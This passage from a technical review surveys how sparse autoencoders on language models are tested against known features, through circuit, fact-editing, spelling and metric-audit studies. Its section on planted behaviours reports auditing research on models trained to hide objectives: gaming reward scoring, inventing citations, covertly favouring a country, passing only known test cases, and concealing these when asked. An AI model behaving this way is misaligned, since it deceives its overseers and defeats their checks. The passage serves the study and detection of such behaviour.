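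Adding the combined key's two vectors gives exactly the original sum of three vectors. The researchers kept the three-attribute key because it matches the known circuit and passes their tests, and the alternatives they tried did no better. But the combined key has only two active vectors per prompt, so a TopK SAE matched to it would have used two active latents instead of three.

The exact meaning of Pos is also uncertain. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used SAEs to study the same circuit and found that the position signal encodes whether the repeated name comes after the word "and". The researchers replaced the relevant outputs of two layers with outputs from almost entirely different prompts in which the repeated name was on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, relative to a baseline of setting those outputs to zero.

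In Makelov and colleagues' templates, "and" always stands between the two names, so this description and Pos label every prompt the same way, and an SAE would get the same grade under either. The two could disagree on sentences with a different structure, and causal tests on these templates cannot show which one would match the model's behavior there.

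## Other labelled or planted concepts in language models

Few language tasks have a hand-traced circuit like the one for indirect object identification, especially in larger models. Researchers have therefore tried other sources of ground truth: attributes that an automatic search can locate, facts about cities, the steps of a hypothetical algorithm, spelling, and behaviours they trained into a model themselves.

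### Locating task attributes automatically

SAGE, the method of Venhoff and colleagues, still needs a task with named attributes, but an automatic search replaces the hand-traced circuit. The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as the indirect object. The direct way to test a connection between two parts of the model is to send the activation from the changed prompt along it and rerun the model, which takes a separate run for every connection. SAGE instead estimates the change in the logit difference $D$ from gradients:

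$$\Delta D \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{g + g'}{2}$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the activations that the connection carries on the original and changed prompts, and $g$ and $g'$ are the gradients of $D$ at those activations. One forward and one backward pass on each prompt give an estimate for every connection. Venhoff and colleagues average the estimates over 250 pairs, keep the connections with the largest effects, and fit a supervised feature dictionary at each place by least squares.

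Most public SAEs decompose the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the model adds its output, but SAGE must decompose the output of a single attention head. To avoid training a new SAE for each head, Venhoff and colleagues take the latents active on the residual stream, keep those that align best with the head's output, and fit new strengths so that the sum of the latents matches that output.

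On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits worked. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse, and their edits to the subject or the name order mostly failed even with 16 changes.

The second task was induction, in which the model continues a repeated pattern with the name that followed it the first time. On Gemma-2-2B, supervised edits worked more than 80% of the time and SAE edits worked 40–50% of the time with 16 changes. With only two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded on 25% of prompts, and one with about 16,000 succeeded on roughly 5%.

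The SAE scores are hard to interpret because SAGE discards the encoder's activation strengths. It tests whether suitable decoder directions are among the active latents, but not whether the SAE would have used them correctly. The answer key is also narrow, because the sentence-completion dictionary came from ten names and two sentences, which allow only 360 different prompts.

The search can also select places with an unexpected role. Changing the subject should not affect the right answer, but at some of these places it made the model predict a general word such as "the". Venhoff and colleagues think the edit weakened the signal against the repeated name instead of replacing it. They say SAGE's main limitation is its reliance on gradient estimates. Researchers must also choose the attributes themselves, because the search finds only where the model uses them.

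### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses facts about the world as ground truth. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language. The researchers keep only facts that the model already gets right.

Suppose a method proposes certain features as the model's representation of "continent". The researchers run the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" but give those features the values they have on a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL scores the two requirements separately and averages them:

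- Cause is how often the target attribute changes to the new value.
- Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

An intervention that did nothing would have a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, for a Disentangle score of about 50%.

The strongest methods in the comparison were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses labels to learn a small set of directions such that replacing the activation along them has the intended effect. A multi-task version also trains the directions to leave other attributes alone. The Disentangle scores on Llama2-7B were:

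| Method | New entities | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE's average was slightly below the score for making no intervention, so it is no evidence that the latents separate attributes. But the comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues trained it on only 100,000 sentences per entity type, and its reconstruction errors can change the model's answers regardless of which latents are replaced. They also chose its latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, but chose neurons by training on the same kind of intervention as the test.

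The labels are uncertain as ground truth because the model may not separate two facts that are distinct in the world. None of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. An SAE that failed to separate those pairs might be describing the model correctly.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose a pair of attributes that can be separated, country and continent. They also selected neurons and latents in the same way, with a mask that learns which ones to replace. In one test they tried to change a city's country without changing its continent. The results at layer 1 were:

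| Units | Country changed | Continent kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Apollo SAE, second version | 86% | 33% | 59% |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Bloom's L1 SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |

The two Apollo SAEs were also trained to preserve the model's final output. DAS shows that the model represents the two facts in separable directions, so a low score here counts against the SAE.

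OpenAI's SAE did as well as the neurons, but the neurons were a weak baseline. The mask for the neurons replaced 89% of them, so it changed the country mostly by swapping nearly the whole activation. It kept the continent 46% of the time, but some of those cases may be pairs of cities on the same continent, where even a full swap would leave the continent the same.

Poor reconstruction explains part of the other SAEs' failure. With Bloom's SAE in place and no intervention, the model retained only about half of its knowledge of the cities. Puzzlingly, the second Apollo SAE left the model with 1% of this knowledge, yet it changed the country correctly 86% of the time. The test used only 40 cities, and Chaudhary and Geiger assigned pairs of cities, not individual cities, to the training and test sets, so the results do not show how any of the methods would do on a new city.

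### Steps of a hypothetical algorithm

*MIB* extends this kind of test to intermediate steps of a computation. For each task, researchers write down an algorithm that the model might follow, and its variables become the answer key. In two-digit addition, one variable is the carry, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. If a method has found the model's carry, replacing it in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

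For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Changing both the order of the answers and their letters separates the two variables, position and letter. The table shows how often replacing each variable in Gemma-2-2B had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

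| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, questions about colours | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Answer letter, questions about colours | 95% | 84% | 73% | 61% |
| Answer position, science questions | 76% | 63% | 54% | 43% |
| Answer letter, science questions | 88% | 82% | 70% | 63% |
| A city's continent | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| A city's country | 57% | 53% | 49% | 49% |
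| A city's language | 62% | 54% | 53% | 45% |
| Carry in addition | 31% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

SAE latents did clearly worse than neurons on multiple choice but only slightly worse on cities. The colour questions had only about 100 training examples, which may be too few to learn a mask over thousands of latents. This cannot be the only reason for the gap, because it was about as large on the science questions, which had more than 2,000 examples.

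The carry results can't be used to judge SAEs, because DAS failed too. *MIB* suggests that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. People carry when they add on paper, but a language model may add in some other way. On the colour questions, DAS reached 93% for the answer position at its best layer, which is good evidence that the model has a variable for answer position.

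Success by a supervised method is not conclusive either. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition based on *MIB* in which one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its average for a city's country on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. They warn that a flexible enough method can learn a variable that the model does not have. Some of the gap between SAEs and the best supervised method may therefore come from what the supervised method learned from its labels.

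### First letters

Spelling provides unambiguous labels. Given a few examples and then "dog has the first letter:", Gemma-2-2B outputs "D", so it must have access to the first letter. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter on the activations at the word itself. For each probe, they then found the Gemma Scope latent with the closest encoder direction.

As on SynthSAEBench, no SAE matched the probes' F1 score, and a higher L0 tended to improve recall but lower precision. The best balance between the two was at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. These values are well below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later suggested for the same model. However, the best value varied by letter, and Chanin and colleagues caution against inferring an ideal L0 from these results.

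In the paper's example of absorption, from an SAE in layer 3, the main latent for "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but missed "short", which the probe classified correctly. A separate latent for "short" had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would.

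Switching off the "short" latent harmed the model's spelling of the word far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from that latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been relying on the absorbed direction.

To measure how common absorption is, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that together detect the letter. One SAE had separate latents for capital and lower-case L, for example, which is harmless splitting. A further latent counts if it raises the F1 score of a combined probe by more than 0.03.
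2. Collect the words that the original probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. Estimate how much switching off each other latent would reduce the model's preference for the right letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0. Absorption also appeared in L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and in both L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B.

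Chanin and colleagues think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses words where several latents share the absorption or the main latent fires weakly. But it could also count some words wrongly. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions exceed a cosine similarity of 0.025 about 12% of the time, so nearly all the evidence comes from the effect of switching the latent off. The measure does not work after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and switching the latent off no longer has an effect.

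First letters avoid the usual trade-off between a realistic model and a certain answer key, because the labels are exact and the language model is an ordinary one. However, the key covers only one simple property, and that property is unusually prone to absorption because every word always implies its first letter. The absorption rate for first letters therefore does not estimate the rate for a concept such as deception, which has no fixed list of words that always imply it.

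### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also train a behaviour into a large model and ask investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others gave four human teams this task. Three found the hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model's answers were scored. The number of successful teams does not show how much SAEs contributed.

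In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools one at a time. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it produced 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct.

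The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removed tokens whose latents had no common theme. Using only ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

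They did seem to help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With the SAE, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations, up from 1 of 16. The SAE showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. If the SAE had made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time, but Sheshadri and colleagues picked the example from 56 models. Three other tools did better than the SAE on this model, with 14 or 15 successes.

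In another case, the agent did not use a relevant clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

Finding a behaviour is a weaker test than recovering a feature, because the answer key is only a description such as "invents citations". It does not specify a direction, when a latent should fire, or whether the behaviour depends on one feature or many. An agent can succeed by chatting with the model without looking at any latent, and can fail even when the SAE has found the right one. The SAE for regulation passed by revealing the general topic, which a latent that fired on any discussion of AI policy would also have done.

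The SAEs may also have lacked a latent for the planted behaviour, because the company Goodfire had released them publicly for the original Llama model, before this additional training. But in another way the test may have been too easy, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training might be spread more widely.

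*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that already withhold information on topics that are politically sensitive in China, so nothing has to be planted. The researchers used a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents to look for what such a model knows. People usually describe a latent from the dataset texts that activate it most, so the researchers worried that a text about a censored event could reveal the answer even if the model knew nothing about the event. They therefore removed texts with sensitive keywords before describing the latents.

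Two latents related to protests fired on a question about symbols used to remember June 4, 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. This suggests that the model connects the date with protests, but not that it has learned the symbols. The historical facts reliably show what the model should be able to answer, but not which features it uses to represent those facts.

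## Testing the metrics used on language models

Few language tasks have known ground-truth features, so most claims about SAEs on language models depend on proxy metrics. Researchers can test these metrics by computing them on SAEs whose true quality is known because the features were planted in the data. They can also replace parts of an SAE with random values and check whether its scores fall.

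### The metrics in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled eight metrics and scored more than 200 SAEs with them. Five of the metrics are intended to measure general quality:

- Sparse probing selects the few latents that best distinguish texts with a concept from other texts, and measures how accurately a classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone.
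- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, then switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two properties always occur together, such as profession and gender, then measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted property are off.
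- Automated interpretation has a language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, and measures how well the description predicts when the latent fires on other texts.
- RAVEL, the test of facts about cities described earlier, measures whether swapping latents between two entities changes only the intended fact.

The SCR score is the share of the possible improvement that the SAE achieves. Suppose the biased classifier is 60% accurate on balanced data, and one trained on unbiased data is 90% accurate. If switching off the latents raises the biased classifier to 70%, the score is $(70-60)/(90-60) = 0.33$.

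SCR and TPP require a choice of how many latents to switch off. The main results in SAEBench use 20, but the audit described next treats 10 as the standard setting.

### Ranking SAEs of known quality

In May 2026, Chanin tested copies of three metrics on SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 planted features. The test covered 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using the five designs from the original benchmark study at seven L0 values. MCC and F1 measured how well each SAE had learned the features' directions and firing. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as MCC and F1 do.

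Chanin added four artificial SAEs. Two had random weights, and one of these also had a threshold that gave it a realistic L0. The third was a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled, so its latents fired at the usual times but added the wrong directions. The fourth was an oracle. Its directions were the 4,096 most common planted features, and it always gave their exact strengths.

The copied metrics use planted features in place of concepts in text. Sparse probing became 92 yes-or-no questions about which features are active. Some are about a single feature and others about a combination, since one human concept may correspond to several features. TPP used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of four professions, and SCR used 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees.

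Automated interpretation and RAVEL could not be copied in this way. Automated interpretation needs readable text and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change, and SynthSAEBench has neither.

The test also had negative controls. Chanin assumed that an SAE could learn only the 4,096 most common features, and some tasks used only the less common ones. If a metric tracks quality on those tasks, it is responding to something other than latents that match the tasks' features.

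The table gives each metric's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A value of +1 means the metric ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Metric | Features tested | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | single, within reach | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing | combinations, within reach | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
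| Sparse probing | combinations, partly within reach | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Sparse probing | single, out of reach | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Sparse probing | combinations, out of reach | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

| Metric | Features tested | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | within reach | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP | out of reach | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
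| SCR | within reach | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and +0.33 could easily be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because the SAEs come from only five designs.

Sparse probing did best, tracking MCC on features within reach but mostly not on the others. However, its accuracy saturates. With 16 latents, probes on almost every trained SAE were more than 99% accurate on single features within reach, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation of +0.49 between the two therefore depends on accuracy differences of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to use for choosing between two good SAEs.

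Sparse probing tracked F1 less well, with correlations from −0.22 to +0.52 on the same tasks. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so often firing weakly at the wrong time barely lowers a latent's score. Chanin leniently counts a metric as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. L0 may also have inflated some correlations with MCC. MCC tends to rise or level off as L0 increases, so any score that rises with L0 for another reason would appear to track MCC.

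TPP failed at the standard setting, where its correlation was almost zero with MCC and −0.69 with F1. The SAEs with the best TPP scores therefore tended to have the least accurate latents. Switching off more latents improved the correlation with MCC, but TPP then correlated even better with quality on features that were out of reach. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to latents that mix features in reach with features out of reach.

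The perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR with 10 latents switched off, even though the metric looks acceptable at that setting. This may be because SCR switches off a fixed number of latents. The oracle has exactly one latent per feature, so if the unwanted property is a single feature, switching off ten latents removes the right one and nine others, some of which the classifier may need. An SAE that spreads the property over several latents would lose less of the useful information. This could also explain why better SAEs score worse when 500 latents are switched off.

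Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEBench's rankings of designs were consistent between 5 and 50 latents but not at 500, which they considered too many for a person to study. The reversal at 500 is therefore outside the range they recommend. The correlation of −0.31 at 50 is within that range, but a value that small could be due to chance.

### Changing the planted data

Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench, with new SAEs for each. The table shows the correlations with MCC among trained SAEs, using 16 latents for sparse probing and 10 for SCR.

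| Planted data | Trained SAEs | Sparse probing, single features within reach | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| Strengths vary more | 5 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Features fire half as often | 5 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| Features fire 1.5 times as often | 5 | +1.00 | −0.10 |

Chanin considers the swing in SCR from +0.90 to −0.10 too large to come from the random choice of tasks, and treats it as a major failure. But the correlation can also vary by chance because there are so few SAEs. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, 45% of the time. Sparse probing swung just as far, from 0.00 to +1.00, and Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between L0 and MCC on those data. The oracle's low rank and the reversal at 500 latents are better evidence against SCR than this swing.

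The altered data also weakened sparse probing's negative control. With the artificial SAEs now included, sparse probing's correlation with MCC on single features out of reach rose from +0.23 to +0.73 when features fired more often and to +0.67 when strengths varied more. A feature without its own latent can still be detected from the latents of features that fire with it. Whether such features affect sparse probing scores therefore depends on how common they are, which nobody knows for a language model.

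MCC is itself an imperfect standard. On a toy network, Bal found that cosine similarity with the true direction predicted a latent's causal effect reasonably well in a good SAE but poorly in a degraded one.

### Noise and training on Gemma-2-2B

A metric can also fail by giving different answers for the same SAE. Chanin scored one public Gemma SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two SAEs' single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

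| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the required difference is larger than the score itself. Using 113 datasets instead of 5 and fitting the classifier more carefully reduced the required difference for sparse probing from 0.035 to 0.004.

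A metric with low noise can still fail to distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing with the larger set of datasets. The metrics also ranked the variants differently. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed more.

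Scores should improve as an SAE trains. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR and TPP and reported that both improved on average. But Chanin found that TPP declined during training in all four SAEs tested when 50 or more latents were turned off, and that SCR declined in both BatchTopK SAEs even with only 10 turned off.

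The two findings may be compatible. In the earlier study, SCR reached 85% of its final value within the first 20 million tokens, while Chanin measured trends only after 100 million. The scores may therefore rise quickly and then fall slowly. Chanin writes that the decline at 500 latents implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the trend analysis leaves out the untrained SAE. A slow decline is still a problem, because the SAEs' reconstruction kept improving during the same period.

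### Shuffled and random SAEs

Chanin also scored a trained Gemma SAE against two of the artificial controls, using a reduced set of tasks:

| Metric | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
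| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change the sparse probing or automated interpretation scores, because both metrics use only the latents' activations. A good score on either is therefore not direct evidence that the SAE has learned the right directions. SAEs with random weights also score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a reader who did not know this could mistake a random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

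SCR fell to zero on both controls, although it ranked trained SAEs badly on planted data. A metric can therefore detect a broken SAE but fail to show which of two working ones is better. TPP also fell, but by only about 1.4 times the standard deviation between repeated runs.

### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues used more demanding baselines, in which part of the SAE stays random while the rest trains normally. They trained them on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. There were three designs:

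- In the frozen decoder, as in the indirect-object study, the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and only its threshold and decoder direction can change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

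Their main comparison, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, puts the baselines close to fully trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline did this well on everything. The results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
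| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, but its RAVEL score was only slightly above the 0.5 or so for making no edit. Its random directions partly reflected the data, because they came from a distribution fitted to the spread of real activations. With uniformly random directions, its sparse probing score was 0.67.

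The other layers add little evidence about editing. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs had RAVEL scores of only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could hardly do much worse. On sparse probing, the gap between trained SAEs and baselines was sometimes larger than in the main comparison. For JumpReLU SAEs on layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best baseline 0.74.

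For each metric, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons for sparse probing, 20 for RAVEL and all 30 for explained variance. The frozen baselines therefore often come close to trained SAEs but do not generally match them.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder had the most striking RAVEL result, but it is also the least random of the three baselines. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction, a minimum similarity of 0.8 still allows the SAE to learn

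$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any unit direction perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can point $u$ almost exactly at that feature and give $w$ a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. The best match among all 73,728 random starting directions would be only about 0.1. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a great deal about a feature.

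Korznikov and colleagues argue that it cannot learn a meaningful direction. They calculate that the chance of any starting direction matching an arbitrary feature at 0.8 or better is less than 1 in $10^{315}$. This calculation does not rule out the partial match of 0.6.

Raising the minimum similarity further, to 0.95, reduced the RAVEL score only from 0.73 to 0.68, a result the paper presents as evidence that the metric hardly depends on learned directions. But even at 0.95, a latent can have a similarity of about 0.31 with a chosen feature. With the directions frozen, the score fell to 0.56. A small learned component thus appears to account for most of the difference between a frozen and a trained decoder on this metric.

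The frozen decoder is also a limited baseline for sparse probing and automated interpretation, because these metrics measure the encoder, which trains freely in both decoder designs. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for both metrics, and it does worse. It scored 0.64 on sparse probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE.

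### Random language models

Another kind of baseline randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) does this for Pythia models of many sizes. It reports that automated interpretation and reconstruction scores are often similar for random and trained models, possibly because a random network preserves some of the sparse structure of its input. For example, a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

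Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on Pythia-1B for SAEBench. Automated interpretation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model than for the random model, but sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher. TPP was higher for the random model. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because probes on a random model start from lower accuracy.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also casts doubt on automated interpretation. It uses a theory that predicts how the mixing of concepts within latents should change with sparsity and reconstruction error. On Gemma SAEs, none of the SAEBench metrics clearly followed the predicted trend, and automated interpretation departed from it most. This result depends on the theory being right, and the theory assumes an idealised account of how the data arise.

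### Why the baselines do worse with an answer key

When the ground truth is known, uninformative baselines usually score far lower than the decompositions they are compared with. This was true of chessboard reconstruction from a random model (0.01 against 0.85), edits with a frozen decoder in the indirect-object study, and chance-level MCC on SynthSAEBench (about 0.13 against roughly 0.75). Othello coverage was an exception, because a random model also scored high.

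The contrast shows that SAEs can learn real structure and that some tests can detect it. It also means that a high sparse probing or automated interpretation score is weak evidence on its own. The important quantity is how far the score exceeds that of a baseline lacking whatever the metric is supposed to measure.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Two SAEs can score similarly on a coarse metric even if one has learned far more than the other, so the results don't show that SAEs on language models have failed to learn real features.

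The contrast also does not prove that the problem lies entirely in the metrics. The chess baseline randomised the model, while the frozen baselines randomised part of the SAE. The tests with answer keys also used SAEs trained on a single game or task. In the indirect-object preprint, SAEs trained on general web text only matched the frozen-decoder control, so some general-purpose SAEs may really be little better than random ones for a particular purpose.

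Training the frozen baselines on SynthSAEBench would help separate these explanations. A frozen decoder's MCC would stay near chance, because its directions cannot change. If its sparse probing score still came close to that of a trained SAE with a high MCC, the metric would clearly be flawed. If the score fell sharply, the small gap on Gemma-2-2B would be stronger evidence of a problem with the SAEs.

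## Whether grades carry over to models with unknown features

Results from a test on known features could carry over to ordinary language models in three ways. Methods that fail the test could also fail on language models, methods that pass could also succeed there, or the test could rank methods in the same order as their performance on language models. One of these can hold without the others. For example, if language models were harder than planted data for every SAE, passing the test would predict little, but the ranking might still be right.

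### Failures and the lower-bound argument

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench as a lower bound. They argue that an SAE that fails on features of exactly the form it was designed for is unlikely to succeed on a language model, whose features may not have that form.

The argument works only if the planted data are no harder than real activations in other respects, such as crowding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, even 10 trillion random features would have an average nearest-neighbour similarity below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Interference also grows with the number of active features, and a 6,000-dimensional model would need about 265 active features to match the interference in SynthSAEBench. If it has fewer, the benchmark is more crowded than the real model.

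Firing rates can also make planted data too hard. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, a BatchTopK SAE recovered far fewer features when all features fired equally often than when their rates had a more realistic long tail. The difficulty of the simpler data was therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the more realistic data.

A failure is more informative when researchers know its cause, because they can look for the same cause in a language model. Chanin and colleagues did this with absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

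In the toy models of wrongly set L0, JumpReLU SAEs tended to settle near the true L0 by themselves, which suggested that they would degrade less than BatchTopK SAEs on a language model when L0 is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained both designs on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. The two behaved similarly at low L0, but at high L0 the JumpReLU SAEs were much better at sparse probing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the cause is the same as in the toy model, but they cannot check this without knowing the true L0.

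### Successes

Matryoshka SAEs are the best example of a toy-model success that carried over to language models. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the new design completely avoided absorption in a toy model built to produce it. The paper also reports improvements on a small language model trained on simple stories. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found far less absorption on Gemma-2-2B, but mixed results for sparse probing and automated interpretation. The toy model correctly predicted that the design would reduce absorption, but it could not show whether the latents would be better in general.

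A more recent attempt started from a much larger improvement on planted data. In the post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of SynthSAEBench's developers had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly propose and test changes to a Matryoshka SAE. Within about two days, F1 on the benchmark rose from 0.88 to 0.97, matching supervised probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

One of the changes came from a 2010 algorithm called LISTA. An ordinary encoder computes a value $h$ for every latent and keeps the largest values as the code $f$. The new encoder then makes one correction and selects again:

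$$h' = h + \eta\, W_{\text{enc}}\big(x - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f\big)$$

The bracketed term is the part of the activation that the first code did not reconstruct, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. A single correction with $\eta = 0.3$ worked best. With more than three corrections, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the planted features less well, much as happened with Matching Pursuit.

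The improved SAE still had only one latent for every four planted features, so a shortage of latents does not by itself prevent accurate detection. The shortage does limit how well the SAE can learn directions. When the developer trained a decoder of the same width on the features' true strengths, MCC reached only about 0.87.

The improvement has not yet carried over to language models. With $\eta = 0.3$, the new encoder seemed to break SAEs trained on language models, and with smaller values the developer could not distinguish any benefit from noise. Some SAEBench scores rose while others fell, and properly evaluating a single change can cost more than $1,000. The developer also suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to one synthetic model. These results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they show that the best setting on synthetic data can be harmful on language models.

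### Comparing the rankings

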